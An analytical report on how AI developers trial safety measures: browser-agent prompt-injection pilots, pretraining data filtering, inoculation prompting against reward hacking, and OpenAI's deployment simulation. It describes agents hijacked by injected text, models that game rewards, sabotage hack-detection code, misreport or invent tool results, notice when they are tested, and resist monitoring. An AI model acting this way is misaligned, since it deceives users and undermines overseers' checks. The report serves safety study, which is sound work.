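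Techlicious' *A Claude for Chrome flaw lets rogue extensions read your Gmail* reported that Anthropic had closed Manifold's reports. Anthropic said that an internal report already covered this flaw and that nobody outside could reach a related flaw. Less than a month after the general release, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described another attack method that affected several companies' agents, including Claude in Chrome.

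The published attack rates measure how often Claude obeys hostile text on a page, so even a rate of zero would not have ruled out these faults. All four reports came after Anthropic had opened the extension to every paying subscriber. That timing is consistent with a small pilot attracting fewer people who look for weaknesses, though new features may also have played a part.

### What 1,000 users can show

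A pilot of this size is good at finding common problems. A fault that affects one user in 100 is almost certain to appear among 1,000 users, while one that affects one in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing. Common problems include websites that confuse the agent, approval requests so frequent that people stop reading them, and classifiers that interrupt harmless tasks. Engineers may also find a kind of attack that was missing from the tests.

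A pilot with no successful attacks is much weaker evidence. By the same rule of thumb, if none of 1,000 users suffers a successful attack, up to 0.3% of users could still suffer one over a similar period, or 3,000 people out of a million.

Even this estimate holds only if attackers treat the pilot and the full release alike, and they have little reason to. Suppose a criminal hides instructions on a page with a million visitors. If one of them uses the agent, the criminal will probably get nothing, since the success rate is 11.2%. If 1,000 do, about 112 attacks will succeed for the same amount of work. Attacks may therefore become worthwhile only after the developer has used a pilot with few attacks to justify a wider release.

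Some victims would also never know they had been attacked. A user would notice a deleted inbox, but an agent that copies a document to a stranger may leave no visible sign, so the number of complaints understates the number of successful attacks.

A developer could combine red-teaming with realistic browsing by planting harmless injections on pages that consenting users visit, much as companies send their own staff fake phishing emails. Anthropic does not describe doing this. Its November post reports laboratory results, but not how many real attacks pilot users encountered or how often the classifiers stopped legitimate tasks. The 2026 announcement lists real-world monitoring among the sources of attacks used to train Claude, but outsiders cannot tell how much live use contributed.

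### Who carries the risk

One objection to the pilot is that Anthropic gained the information while its customers risked their data. BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser* notes that only Max subscribers, who paid $100 or $200 a month, could join the waitlist. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* tells current users that they remain responsible for what Claude does on their behalf, including messages it sends and purchases it makes.

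In Anthropic's defence, the participants had volunteered, and the company had published the failure rate before they began. It asked for people whose computers held nothing safety-critical or otherwise sensitive, and advised them to keep the agent away from financial, legal and medical sites. Limiting the pilot to 1,000 people also limited the total damage the agent could do. If a serious flaw had appeared, Anthropic could have withdrawn the extension before most of its customers had used it.

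This is a good answer for the volunteers, but they could not consent for others affected, such as people who had emailed them or employers whose documents were in their work accounts. The volunteers' consent was also based on the 11.2% figure, and neither they nor Anthropic knew how poorly the same safeguards would do against the stronger attacks used in November.

The argument from consent weakened as Anthropic widened access. Someone who installs a standard feature of a paid plan may not have read the warnings, which someone who joins a waitlist for an experiment probably has. By then Anthropic had much better defences, but it had also relaxed some limits. Claude now asks for permission to open financial sites, which Anthropic had blocked during the pilot. However, Anthropic now prohibits Claude from making purchases, which pilot users could approve.

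### OpenAI's wider release and optional restrictions

On 21 October 2025, OpenAI released Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, and offered a preview of its agent to all Plus, Pro and Business subscribers at once instead of starting with a small group. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) cites thousands of hours of red-teaming but gives no attack success rate. The agent could not download files or install extensions, and it paused on sensitive sites, such as banking sites, unless the user was watching. Users could also run it logged out of their accounts, which limited what an attacker could reach. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would not stop every attack and told users to weigh the tradeoffs.

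Fortune (2025) reported that within two days, several people had posted on social media examples of successful attacks. Willison complained that the main defence seemed to be expecting users to watch the agent constantly. OpenAI's head of security then described further measures, but Willison still worried that several imperfect layers of defence would create a false sense of security.

OpenAI found new ways to attack its browser agent without needing a wide release. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained to invent attacks. The model could simulate the agent's response to each attack and revise the attack before finalizing it. It found methods that had not appeared in human red-teaming or outside reports. In one demonstration, an email caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the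 user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained the agent against the new attacks and sent the update to all Atlas users, but said that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

OpenAI planned to retire Atlas on 9 August 2026 and move its features into the ChatGPT app and a Chrome extension. BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* reports that the company had struggled to persuade people to switch browsers, and does not mention safety as a reason.

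Meanwhile, OpenAI had added an optional Lockdown Mode for organisations in February 2026 and for personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the setting limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request can carry data to an attacker. This protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack. OpenAI says most people do not need it, and it labels riskier features so users can decide whether to accept the risk. But Lockdown Mode also switches off the agent, so anyone who wants ChatGPT to act in a browser must still rely on safeguards that sometimes fail.

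## Changes to training that cannot be tried on users first

A change to training becomes part of the model and reaches every user, so a developer cannot switch it on for one customer and off for another, as OpenAI can with Lockdown Mode. The developer also has to pay for the training run before it can try the change in a shadow deployment or a pilot.

Since 2025, developers have had to make this kind of decision about two techniques. Data filtering removes dangerous text from a model's training data so that the model never learns the information. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that a certain shortcut is allowed. They hope that a model that has learned to take shortcuts with permission will not go on to deceive or sabotage in other situations.

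### How a data filter works

Models acquire most of their factual knowledge in pretraining, when they learn to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Later training can teach a model to refuse questions about pathogens, but the knowledge usually remains, and anyone who can retrain the model can make it accessible again. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download and alter. Once someone has downloaded a copy, the developer cannot screen its use with a classifier or recall it.

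In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on text filtered to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. To filter the text, software first searches each document for specialist terms (about 6,000, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* web page) and passes documents that contain fewer than two. This step needs no AI model and cleared about 92% of the collection. A small classifier, trained on some 198,000 labelled examples, can then score the rest and reject those above a threshold, so a school textbook that mentions pathogens may be kept.

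The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing needed for training. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and for the main part of pretraining they dropped every document the search had flagged, 8.4% of the total. In a final phase on higher-quality text, one version dropped everything flagged (9.4%), while another kept flagged documents that the classifier rated harmless and dropped 5%.

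The researchers measured the result with a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and wrote a harder version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge.

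More unusually, the filtered models resisted retraining. Attackers can undo most earlier safeguards on open models within a few hundred training steps. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, and the filtering still gave substantial protection. They also retrained models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, as a business might do with its own documents. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival safeguard that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful text, but it didn't increase the filtered models' knowledge of the filtered material.

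The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $140 at an assumed rent of $4 per chip per hour. An attacker who can afford that can probably afford 100,000 steps. The researchers think good training text will be harder to get than computing power. Creating the test questions and documents used in the attack cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

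### What the filter does not prevent

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and asked them with and without the abstract of a scientific paper containing the answer. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, so an agent that can search the web could find much of what the filter removed. Circuit breaking complements filtering because it made models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

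The researchers reply that if a search tool can find the information, so can the person using it, and the model adds little. This is convincing for a single fact but less so for a long project, in which a model might read fifty papers and explain where an experiment went wrong. A test that gives the model the right abstract doesn't measure that kind of help.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on conduct. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that this sometimes made their models easier to trick into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a few documents, whereas a tendency to insult people or comply with harmful requests does not depend on any particular text. They also found that adding false information about biological threats to the training data often raised the filtered models' scores.

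The most common objection is that defenders need the same knowledge. Someone developing a vaccine has to know how a virus spreads between mammals, and a model trained without the relevant papers cannot help. The filtered models did nearly as well as unfiltered ones on school and college biology questions. But these tests barely measure the ability to do expert work, and Anthropic's classifiers performed worst on graduate-level questions.

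O'Brien and colleagues offer a better reply, which makes use of the weakness with search. A company that keeps its weights private could train a model that lacks the sensitive knowledge, then connect it to a database of sensitive papers only for trusted users. Vetting those users would take staff time, as it does for exemptions from Anthropic's classifiers. The method would not work for open-weight models, because their users can supply any papers they like.

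### Anthropic's experiment and OpenAI's open models

Anthropic published its own experiment the same month in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on ordinary text and one on text with information about CBRN weapons filtered out. Filtering lowered the score on a multiple-choice test about such weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the advantage over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly.

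The reduction of a third was small in absolute terms. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4. By that formula, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered one about 8%. The difference is well outside the stated margins of error, but a model that knew so little to begin with is weak evidence about one that knows nearly everything on the test.

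The experiment also showed that testing only the filter can be badly misleading. The researchers compared several classifiers on invented documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and a much smaller trained model scored 0.94. Running Sonnet on the whole collection was too expensive, so they tried the small model with Sonnet as a second check. Models pretrained on text filtered this way scored slightly higher on weapons questions, while filtering with the small model alone lowered the score. The researchers would not have discovered this without pretraining models on the filtered text. Chen and colleagues suspect that the invented documents were too unlike real ones.

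OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. OpenAI says it targeted hazardous biosecurity knowledge in particular and reused filters built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half. For the same study, OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, and the result was still less capable than o3, one of its closed models. The comparison was useful for deciding whether to publish the weights, but it doesn't show how much the filter contributed, because o3 differs from gpt-oss in many other ways.

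### Permission to cheat

Inoculation prompting deals with a problem that arises later in training, during reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as programming exercises, software grades the results, and training makes highly graded behaviour more likely. Sometimes the model finds a way to get a high grade without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it might write a program that exits with a "success" code before any test has run.

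MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) that reward hacking can have much wider effects. They taught a model about reward hacks, then trained it on real programming tasks from Claude's training that they knew could be hacked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave on tests unrelated to programming exercises. Asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made its answers in conversation look fine, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

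The researchers then changed one line of the instructions the model received during reinforcement learning, telling it that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but its misbehaviour on the other tests fell by 75% to 90%. Anthropic said it had begun using the technique in training Claude and recommended it as a backstop for cheating that other measures miss.

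*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) offers a mathematical account of why this might work. Training changes a model only as far as the rewarded answers differ from what it would have written anyway. In simplified form:

pressure to change = ln(share of cheating among rewarded answers ÷ share of cheating the prompt already produces)

Suppose 80% of rewarded answers involve cheating. If a model cheats 5% of the time under a neutral prompt, the pressure is ln(0.80/0.05), or about 2.8. If a prompt that permits cheating raises that rate to 60% before any training, the pressure is ln(0.80/0.60), or about 0.3. The prompt already accounts for most of the cheating, so training puts much less pressure on the model to become more inclined to cheat in general.

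By the same formula, the technique should fail if the model ignores the permission and cheats only 6% of the time, because the pressure stays at about 2.6. In practice, prompts written to bring out a bad trait often failed to do so in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), perhaps because the model refused. The researchers had to write ten versions of one prompt, and the most effective was a request to play a villainous adviser.

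A model told thousands of times in training that shortcuts are fine might take them with customers. Developers answer that they give this permission only in training. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes one version of the procedure, in which software puts a randomly chosen prompt before the user's first message in each training example, and nobody adds it when the model is in use. Some evidence from a simpler setting supports this. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, a model trained on examples of cheating together with prompts that asked for it did not learn to cheat without such a prompt. But in the reinforcement learning experiment, the model still cheated when given the training prompt. Developers still have to repair the tasks that reward cheating, because a coding assistant that fakes its test results is a bad product even if it behaves well otherwise.

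### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Later research strengthened this worry by showing that bad behaviour can become rare by default and still return when instructions resemble those used in training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt. They behaved well under ordinary instructions but badly when told "You are evil". More worryingly, instructions that merely mentioned writing code, including one about secure code, brought back some of the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Conditional misalignment* that inoculated versions of GPT-4.1 still misbehaved under some harmless-looking instructions.

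The effect can be large. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a variant that ties the permission to an invented word for a quarantined environment. The table shows the model's misalignment scores when the instructions contained that word or related ones.

| Cue in the instructions | Misalignment, tests similar to training | Misalignment, different tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.17 |
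| "Sandbox" | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| "Simulation" | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| The invented word | 0.51 | 0.37 |

Even telling the model it was not in quarantine often triggered the behaviour. This is awkward for a developer, because programmers run agents in sandboxes every day and may well mention this to the agents.

A list of forbidden phrases would be a poor defence. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt is most likely to revive a behaviour when it puts the model in an internal state close to its state in training. Similarity in internal state predicted the behaviour better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The evidence is a correlation in one family of small models, but it suggests that developers could search for triggers by looking at activations, as the jailbreak probes do.

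*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes giving permission only in examples that contain the bad behaviour and pairing clean examples with neutral, unrelated or contrary instructions, so that fewer prompts trigger that behaviour. The developer must know which examples are bad to do this, and could delete them instead unless they also teach something useful.

### Choosing before the run

A developer has to choose a data filter before pretraining begins. Measuring the filter's effect at full size would require training a second full-size model without it. If the filter adds 0.83% to the computing, the second model takes about 120 times as much computing as the filter. No developer would do that just to decide whether to use the filter, so a sensible developer tests it on small models and adopts it for the large one without direct proof that it works at that size.

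The computing required is a smaller drawback, however, than the useful knowledge that the filter removes by mistake. Developers may not notice this loss until customers start asking questions. Small-scale tests are most valuable if they measure it, using expert-level questions as well as school-level ones.

Filtering out too much training data is easier to correct than filtering out too little. A developer that has filtered too much can train the finished model on the missing documents, as long as it kept them. If the 8.4% of documents that O'Brien and colleagues removed were of average length, they would amount to about 42 of the 500 billion tokens in the main phase, and training on them would take about a twelfth of the compute used in that phase. The true figure is probably higher, since long documents are more likely to contain two of the listed terms. Filtering too little is harder to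 correct because, as Chen and colleagues note, it is difficult to remove knowledge from a finished model with existing methods without damaging other abilities. The developer of an open-weight model cannot correct this mistake at all once the weights are public.

This is a reason to filter strictly when in doubt, at least for open-weight models. It also means developers cannot expect a filter to be very hard for attackers to undo but very easy for themselves, although a developer who has all the removed documents has a large advantage.

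Anthropic has studied ways to put off the decision. Its blog describes a December 2025 method that concentrates dangerous knowledge in some of a model's parameters so that developers can remove it after training. Another method, from July 2026, confines the knowledge to modules developers can switch on or off. If either worked at full scale, a company could train one model and decide later who gets which version.

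An inoculation prompt, a line added to the training instructions, is much easier to try. Reinforcement learning proceeds from saved copies of the model, so a developer can continue training from one copy with and without the line and compare the results. If the results are bad, the developer returns to the saved copy and loses only the training done since. The potential harm is also different, because training with the line could create triggers that nobody has thought to test. Every copy of the released model would contain these triggers, and deleting the line from the training instructions would not remove them.

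Because the drawbacks are so small, even a modest chance of success justifies adopting the technique, provided that the triggers are rare or their effects are mild. The published experiments give a good idea of how to look for triggers, but not of how often ordinary users would encounter one.

### Whether results from small models carry over

The main evidence on filtering comes from models far smaller than the ones developers worry about. The larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion parameters, 17 times as many as each model in *Deep Ignorance*, and the leading closed models may well be larger. O'Brien and colleagues also trained their models only until the unfiltered one answered half of the weapons-related questions correctly, and did not turn them into chatbots.

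Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered out individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents. Filtered models then needed more computing to match the medical performance of unfiltered ones. The factor grew with model size and reached 7,000 for the largest models, which have 1.8 billion parameters. If that trend continued, filtering would work better on large models than on small ones.

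Filtering will keep working on larger models only if they cannot work out the missing knowledge from the biology and chemistry that the filter leaves in. No experiment on a 1.8-billion-parameter model can settle this, because a model that small reasons too poorly to try. The filter must also stay accurate on a much larger collection. If one document in 10,000 is dangerous and the filter misses 5% of those, 5,000 dangerous documents remain in a collection of a billion, and 50,000 remain in a collection ten times as large. A large model may also learn more from each of them than a small one would.

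The finding that filtering does not harm general ability also assumes that developers can replace the text they remove. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered text from a larger pool so that both models in a pair trained on the same amount. O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the remaining text for the same reason. A developer that already trains on everything it can find has no larger pool. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that with enough computing power, models learn best from an unfiltered collection, even one that includes low-quality text. The paper studies filters for quality rather than danger, and danger filters remove much less text, but removing text could still harm general ability more in the largest training runs than small experiments suggest.

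Researchers disagree even about whether results from one subject apply to another. Filtering training data has been the preferred safeguard for AI models of biology, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of prose. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the findings about language models apply to these biological models.

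Inoculation prompting has been tested closer to real conditions from the start, since Anthropic's experiment used tasks from Claude's own training. But the researchers picked tasks that could be hacked and taught the model the hacks beforehand. In an ordinary run the model would cheat less, so the prompt would have less misbehaviour to prevent. The 75% to 90% reduction will carry over only if the prompt also covers kinds of cheating that nobody foresaw. Even known kinds have been hard to inoculate against. In *how hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, none of the prompts tested on a dataset of realistic reward hacks gave a clean reduction in misalignment, although similar prompts had worked on simpler data.

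### What developers disclosed by 2026

O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but that none had said precisely what it removed or how it judged the result. Later documents give little more detail. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic describes its data filtering only as "deduplication and classification". Anthropic still needed the classifiers after this filtering, because it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

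The word "filtering" also covers very different practices. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists it as part of the safety work on a new language model, but the filter removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content. The developers plan to filter for individual harms in later models. Developers of biology models have targeted more specific data. The training data of Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

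Developers can also leave out certain training exercises instead of filtering text. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that model's system card, thezvi writes that Opus 5 is weaker at cyberattacks than Anthropic's most capable models partly because the company avoided relevant training. Skipping exercises takes less work than filtering, and the developer can add them later.

Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer that uses inoculation prompting, and its researchers still regard it as necessary. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* is a 2026 study of a model deliberately trained to hack its rewards. In it, Qi, Wright and colleagues write that reward hacking is very hard to eliminate from large training runs and will probably get harder to eliminate as models improve. They expect developers to need better monitoring and training tasks, along with inoculation prompting to limit the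 damage from the reward hacking that those measures miss.

None of these documents compares a full-size model trained with either technique to one trained without it. Such comparisons are difficult even for a developer with complete records. Anthropic searched its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series for the origin of a reasoning fault in Mythos 5 and found no definite cause. It found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced the fault on a separate test. Newer Claude models also show less of the fault, and Anthropic says the added exercises may explain part of the improvement.

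## OpenAI's forecasts of behaviour from past conversations

Before releasing a model, a developer can compare versions of it on realistic requests by having them respond to past user conversations. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation, and in June 2026 it published a study of how well the method predicts a new model's behaviour.

To forecast how an unreleased model will behave, OpenAI has it write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations, after software has removed identifying details. Another model then grades each reply for 20 kinds of failure, such as hateful content or made-up search results. The share of replies that fail is the forecast. After the release, OpenAI grades a sample of live replies in the same way and compares the two rates.

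### Forecasts fixed before anyone saw the results

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. For each model after GPT-5, they compared forecast rates of behaviour with live rates. They analysed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 only after the results were known, when it is easy to adjust a method to fit them, even unintentionally.

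For GPT-5.4, the researchers guarded against this by registering their forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before the release. They improved the simulation after the release and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the live results.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the three releases. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

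| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported or invented tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Claims that the model's own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
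| Calculations presented as web searches | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers also tested whether the simulation could predict if a failure would become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right about 12 (92%). OpenAI's standard test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models fail, was right about 7 (54%). The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeats the percentages but omits the number of cases. Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, the only model with blind forecasts. The simulation was right about all four and the standard test about two.

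These results are some evidence for the simulation, but much less than the percentages suggest. Three of the standard test's six misses were ties on extremist content, which no model produced on that test, so the test predicted no change. The simulation got the direction right each time, but its forecasts differed by only about one case in 200,000 replies. The two methods disagreed on two of the other ten cases, both about help with violent crime, and the simulation was right on both.

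The simulation's average score was slightly worse than that of an even simpler method, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, including 8 of the 11 whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, assuming no change is bound to do badly on failures selected because their rates changed, and a developer can't identify those failures before release.

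The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, the researchers' term for a model using its browser tool to do sums while behaving as if it had searched the web. This first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search through simulated replies would have revealed it before that model's release. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast a sharp fall, but the live rate tripled to 21 times the forecast.

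To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own live traffic, so that any remaining gap between simulated and live rates had to come from the simulation's set-up. Differences in set-up explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live environment, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated test replies with different software from the live service, and they have since corrected this.

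### Whether models recognise the test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own exchanges and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of records from standard tests as tests, depending on the kind of test, compared with 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Standard tests were often recognisable from exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". The live conversations mistaken for tests mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

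GPT-5.2's private reasoning also included unprompted discussion of how the model was being monitored or graded. This occurred in 62% to 76% of the standard alignment tests, but in only 0.12% of live conversations.

In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reasoned about oversight respected warnings more often in live use than in comparable tests. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer.

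Newer models may reduce the simulation's advantage. OpenAI now warns that inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal that a task is artificial. thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Some of the graders also rely on a model's private reasoning to detect deception, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

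### What a clean result can rule out

The rule of thumb used for the browser tests applies here too: if n attempts produce no failures, the true failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. The rule comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability of seeing no failures at a rate of p, to 5%. For 1.3 million conversations, the limit is about 2.3 failures per million. A service that writes a billion replies a day could produce about 2,300 such failures daily even if none appeared in the sample.

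Even that figure is too low, because the 1.3 million conversations are spread over four models. Each forecast uses about 200,000, which raises the limit to 15 per million, or 15,000 failures a day. This limit also holds only if the grader detects every failure. If it detects half, the limit doubles. To show that a failure is rarer than one in 10 million, a developer would need about 30 million replies without one.

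New kinds of failure are harder to rule out because nobody has written a grader for them. Williams and colleagues ran an automated search of 700,000 live GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that the search would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times. If so, the result rules out only new kinds that occur in more than about 29 per million conversations.

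These limits are acceptable for made-up search results, but not for instructions that could help someone build a biological weapon. As one remedy, the researchers suggest replaying more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. If 1% of conversations accounted for 90% of failures, replaying only those would make each reply 90 times as likely to reveal one. Oversampling would not help with dangers that arise only from abilities a new model's predecessors lacked, so developers still need red-teaming.

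### Changing users, live tools and private data

Users may ask a new model for different things than they asked the old one. For GPT-5.4, these changes in requests caused less forecast error than flaws in the simulation did, but the four models were closely related. Failure rates also drift while a model is in use. The rate of a typical failure varied more during one model's time in use than between that model and the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this.

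Tasks that involve tools are harder to replay, since an agent may make hundreds of calls to files and websites that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to online services.

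To check the result, the researchers showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, they had used the same judge, based on GPT-5.4, to refine the simulation, and a more capable model might notice flaws that it missed.

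Because of privacy rules, the ChatGPT study includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes enterprise customers, conversations with attached files, and companies that build products on OpenAI's models. Its forecasts therefore miss much of the work in which a failure could be expensive.

No outside researchers appear to have replicated the study, and they could not repeat it exactly without OpenAI's conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them. In the main study, forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would fail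 more often, compared with 50% for guessing. That is good enough for a rough check on a company's claims about ordinary chat. But errors were about 37 times as large for failures involving tool use as for other failures, because WildChat contains hardly any tool use.

### Comparing a model with and without a technique

Developers could use replay to make the comparison that is missing for data filtering and inoculation prompting. A developer would train one version of a model with the technique and one without, have both respond to the same past conversations, and count the failures. Unlike in a randomised live test, both versions would receive identical requests and no user would go unprotected. The developer could also count the harmless requests that each version refused, to estimate part of how much the technique reduces the model's usefulness. Replay suits inoculation prompting better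 than data filtering, because with inoculation prompting both versions can start from one saved copy of the model, while data filtering would need a second full training run.

If a failure occurs 20 times in 100,000 replies and a technique halves it, the developer would expect 40 failures in 200,000 conversations without the technique and 20 with it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only a little over 1% of the time. If the failure were ten times rarer, the expected counts would be 4 and 2, and chance could easily produce that difference. The method therefore suits techniques against common failures, such as false claims about completed work, much better than techniques against rare ones, such as helping someone make weapons.

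Comparing two simulations also cancels some of their errors. The simulated harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the live rates were 56.0 and 63.4. The simulated rates were 33% and 42% too low, but comparing them correctly indicated little change. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate with GPT-5.2's live rate would have wrongly predicted a fall of about a third. The errors do not cancel if a simulation misses a behaviour almost completely. The GPT-5.4 simulation showed so little calculator hacking that a technique against it would have had almost nothing to reduce.

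OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, includes a similar comparison of two whole models. Researchers had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 continue the same coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They estimated that GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often, almost always in minor ways. Failures at the second-highest level of severity occurred in 0.01% of cases for both models, and neither model had any at the highest level. Because the two models differ in many ways, the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one safety technique.

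The same report calls the replay of ChatGPT conversations "still experimental" and warns that its biases are sometimes significant. The replay suggested that GPT-5.5 made up facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused grading errors, and promised to investigate. thezvi objected in *GPT 5.5* that a developer that hasn't had time to investigate flaws in its test must assume the worst until it has. Under that rule, a developer could delay a release because of an unreliable forecast but could not use one to justify a release.

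OpenAI kept using the method for later models. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many serious warnings for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. This could mean Astra behaves better, but fewer warnings are weaker evidence of that when the newer model is also harder to monitor.

OpenAI says that simulation has helped "inform mitigations and deployment decisions", but it gives no example of a safety technique that it adopted or rejected as a result. It also has not published a simulation of one model with and without a particular technique. *How we measure alignment* names fixed sets of test tasks, rather than simulation, as the company's way of testing mitigations.

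## Competitors testing together

OpenAI's simulations need conversations that only OpenAI has, but many other safety tests work on any company's model. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own internal tests on each other's public models. They exchanged results before publishing them on 27 August, to reduce the chance of a serious misunderstanding.

### What the two companies found in 2025

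Each company tested the other's models through a public API, the interface that lets outside programmers use a model, so neither tested the finished ChatGPT or Claude products. Each also relaxed some of its external safety filters for the other's tests, because a filter that blocked a question about explosives, for example, would have hidden how the model itself would answer.

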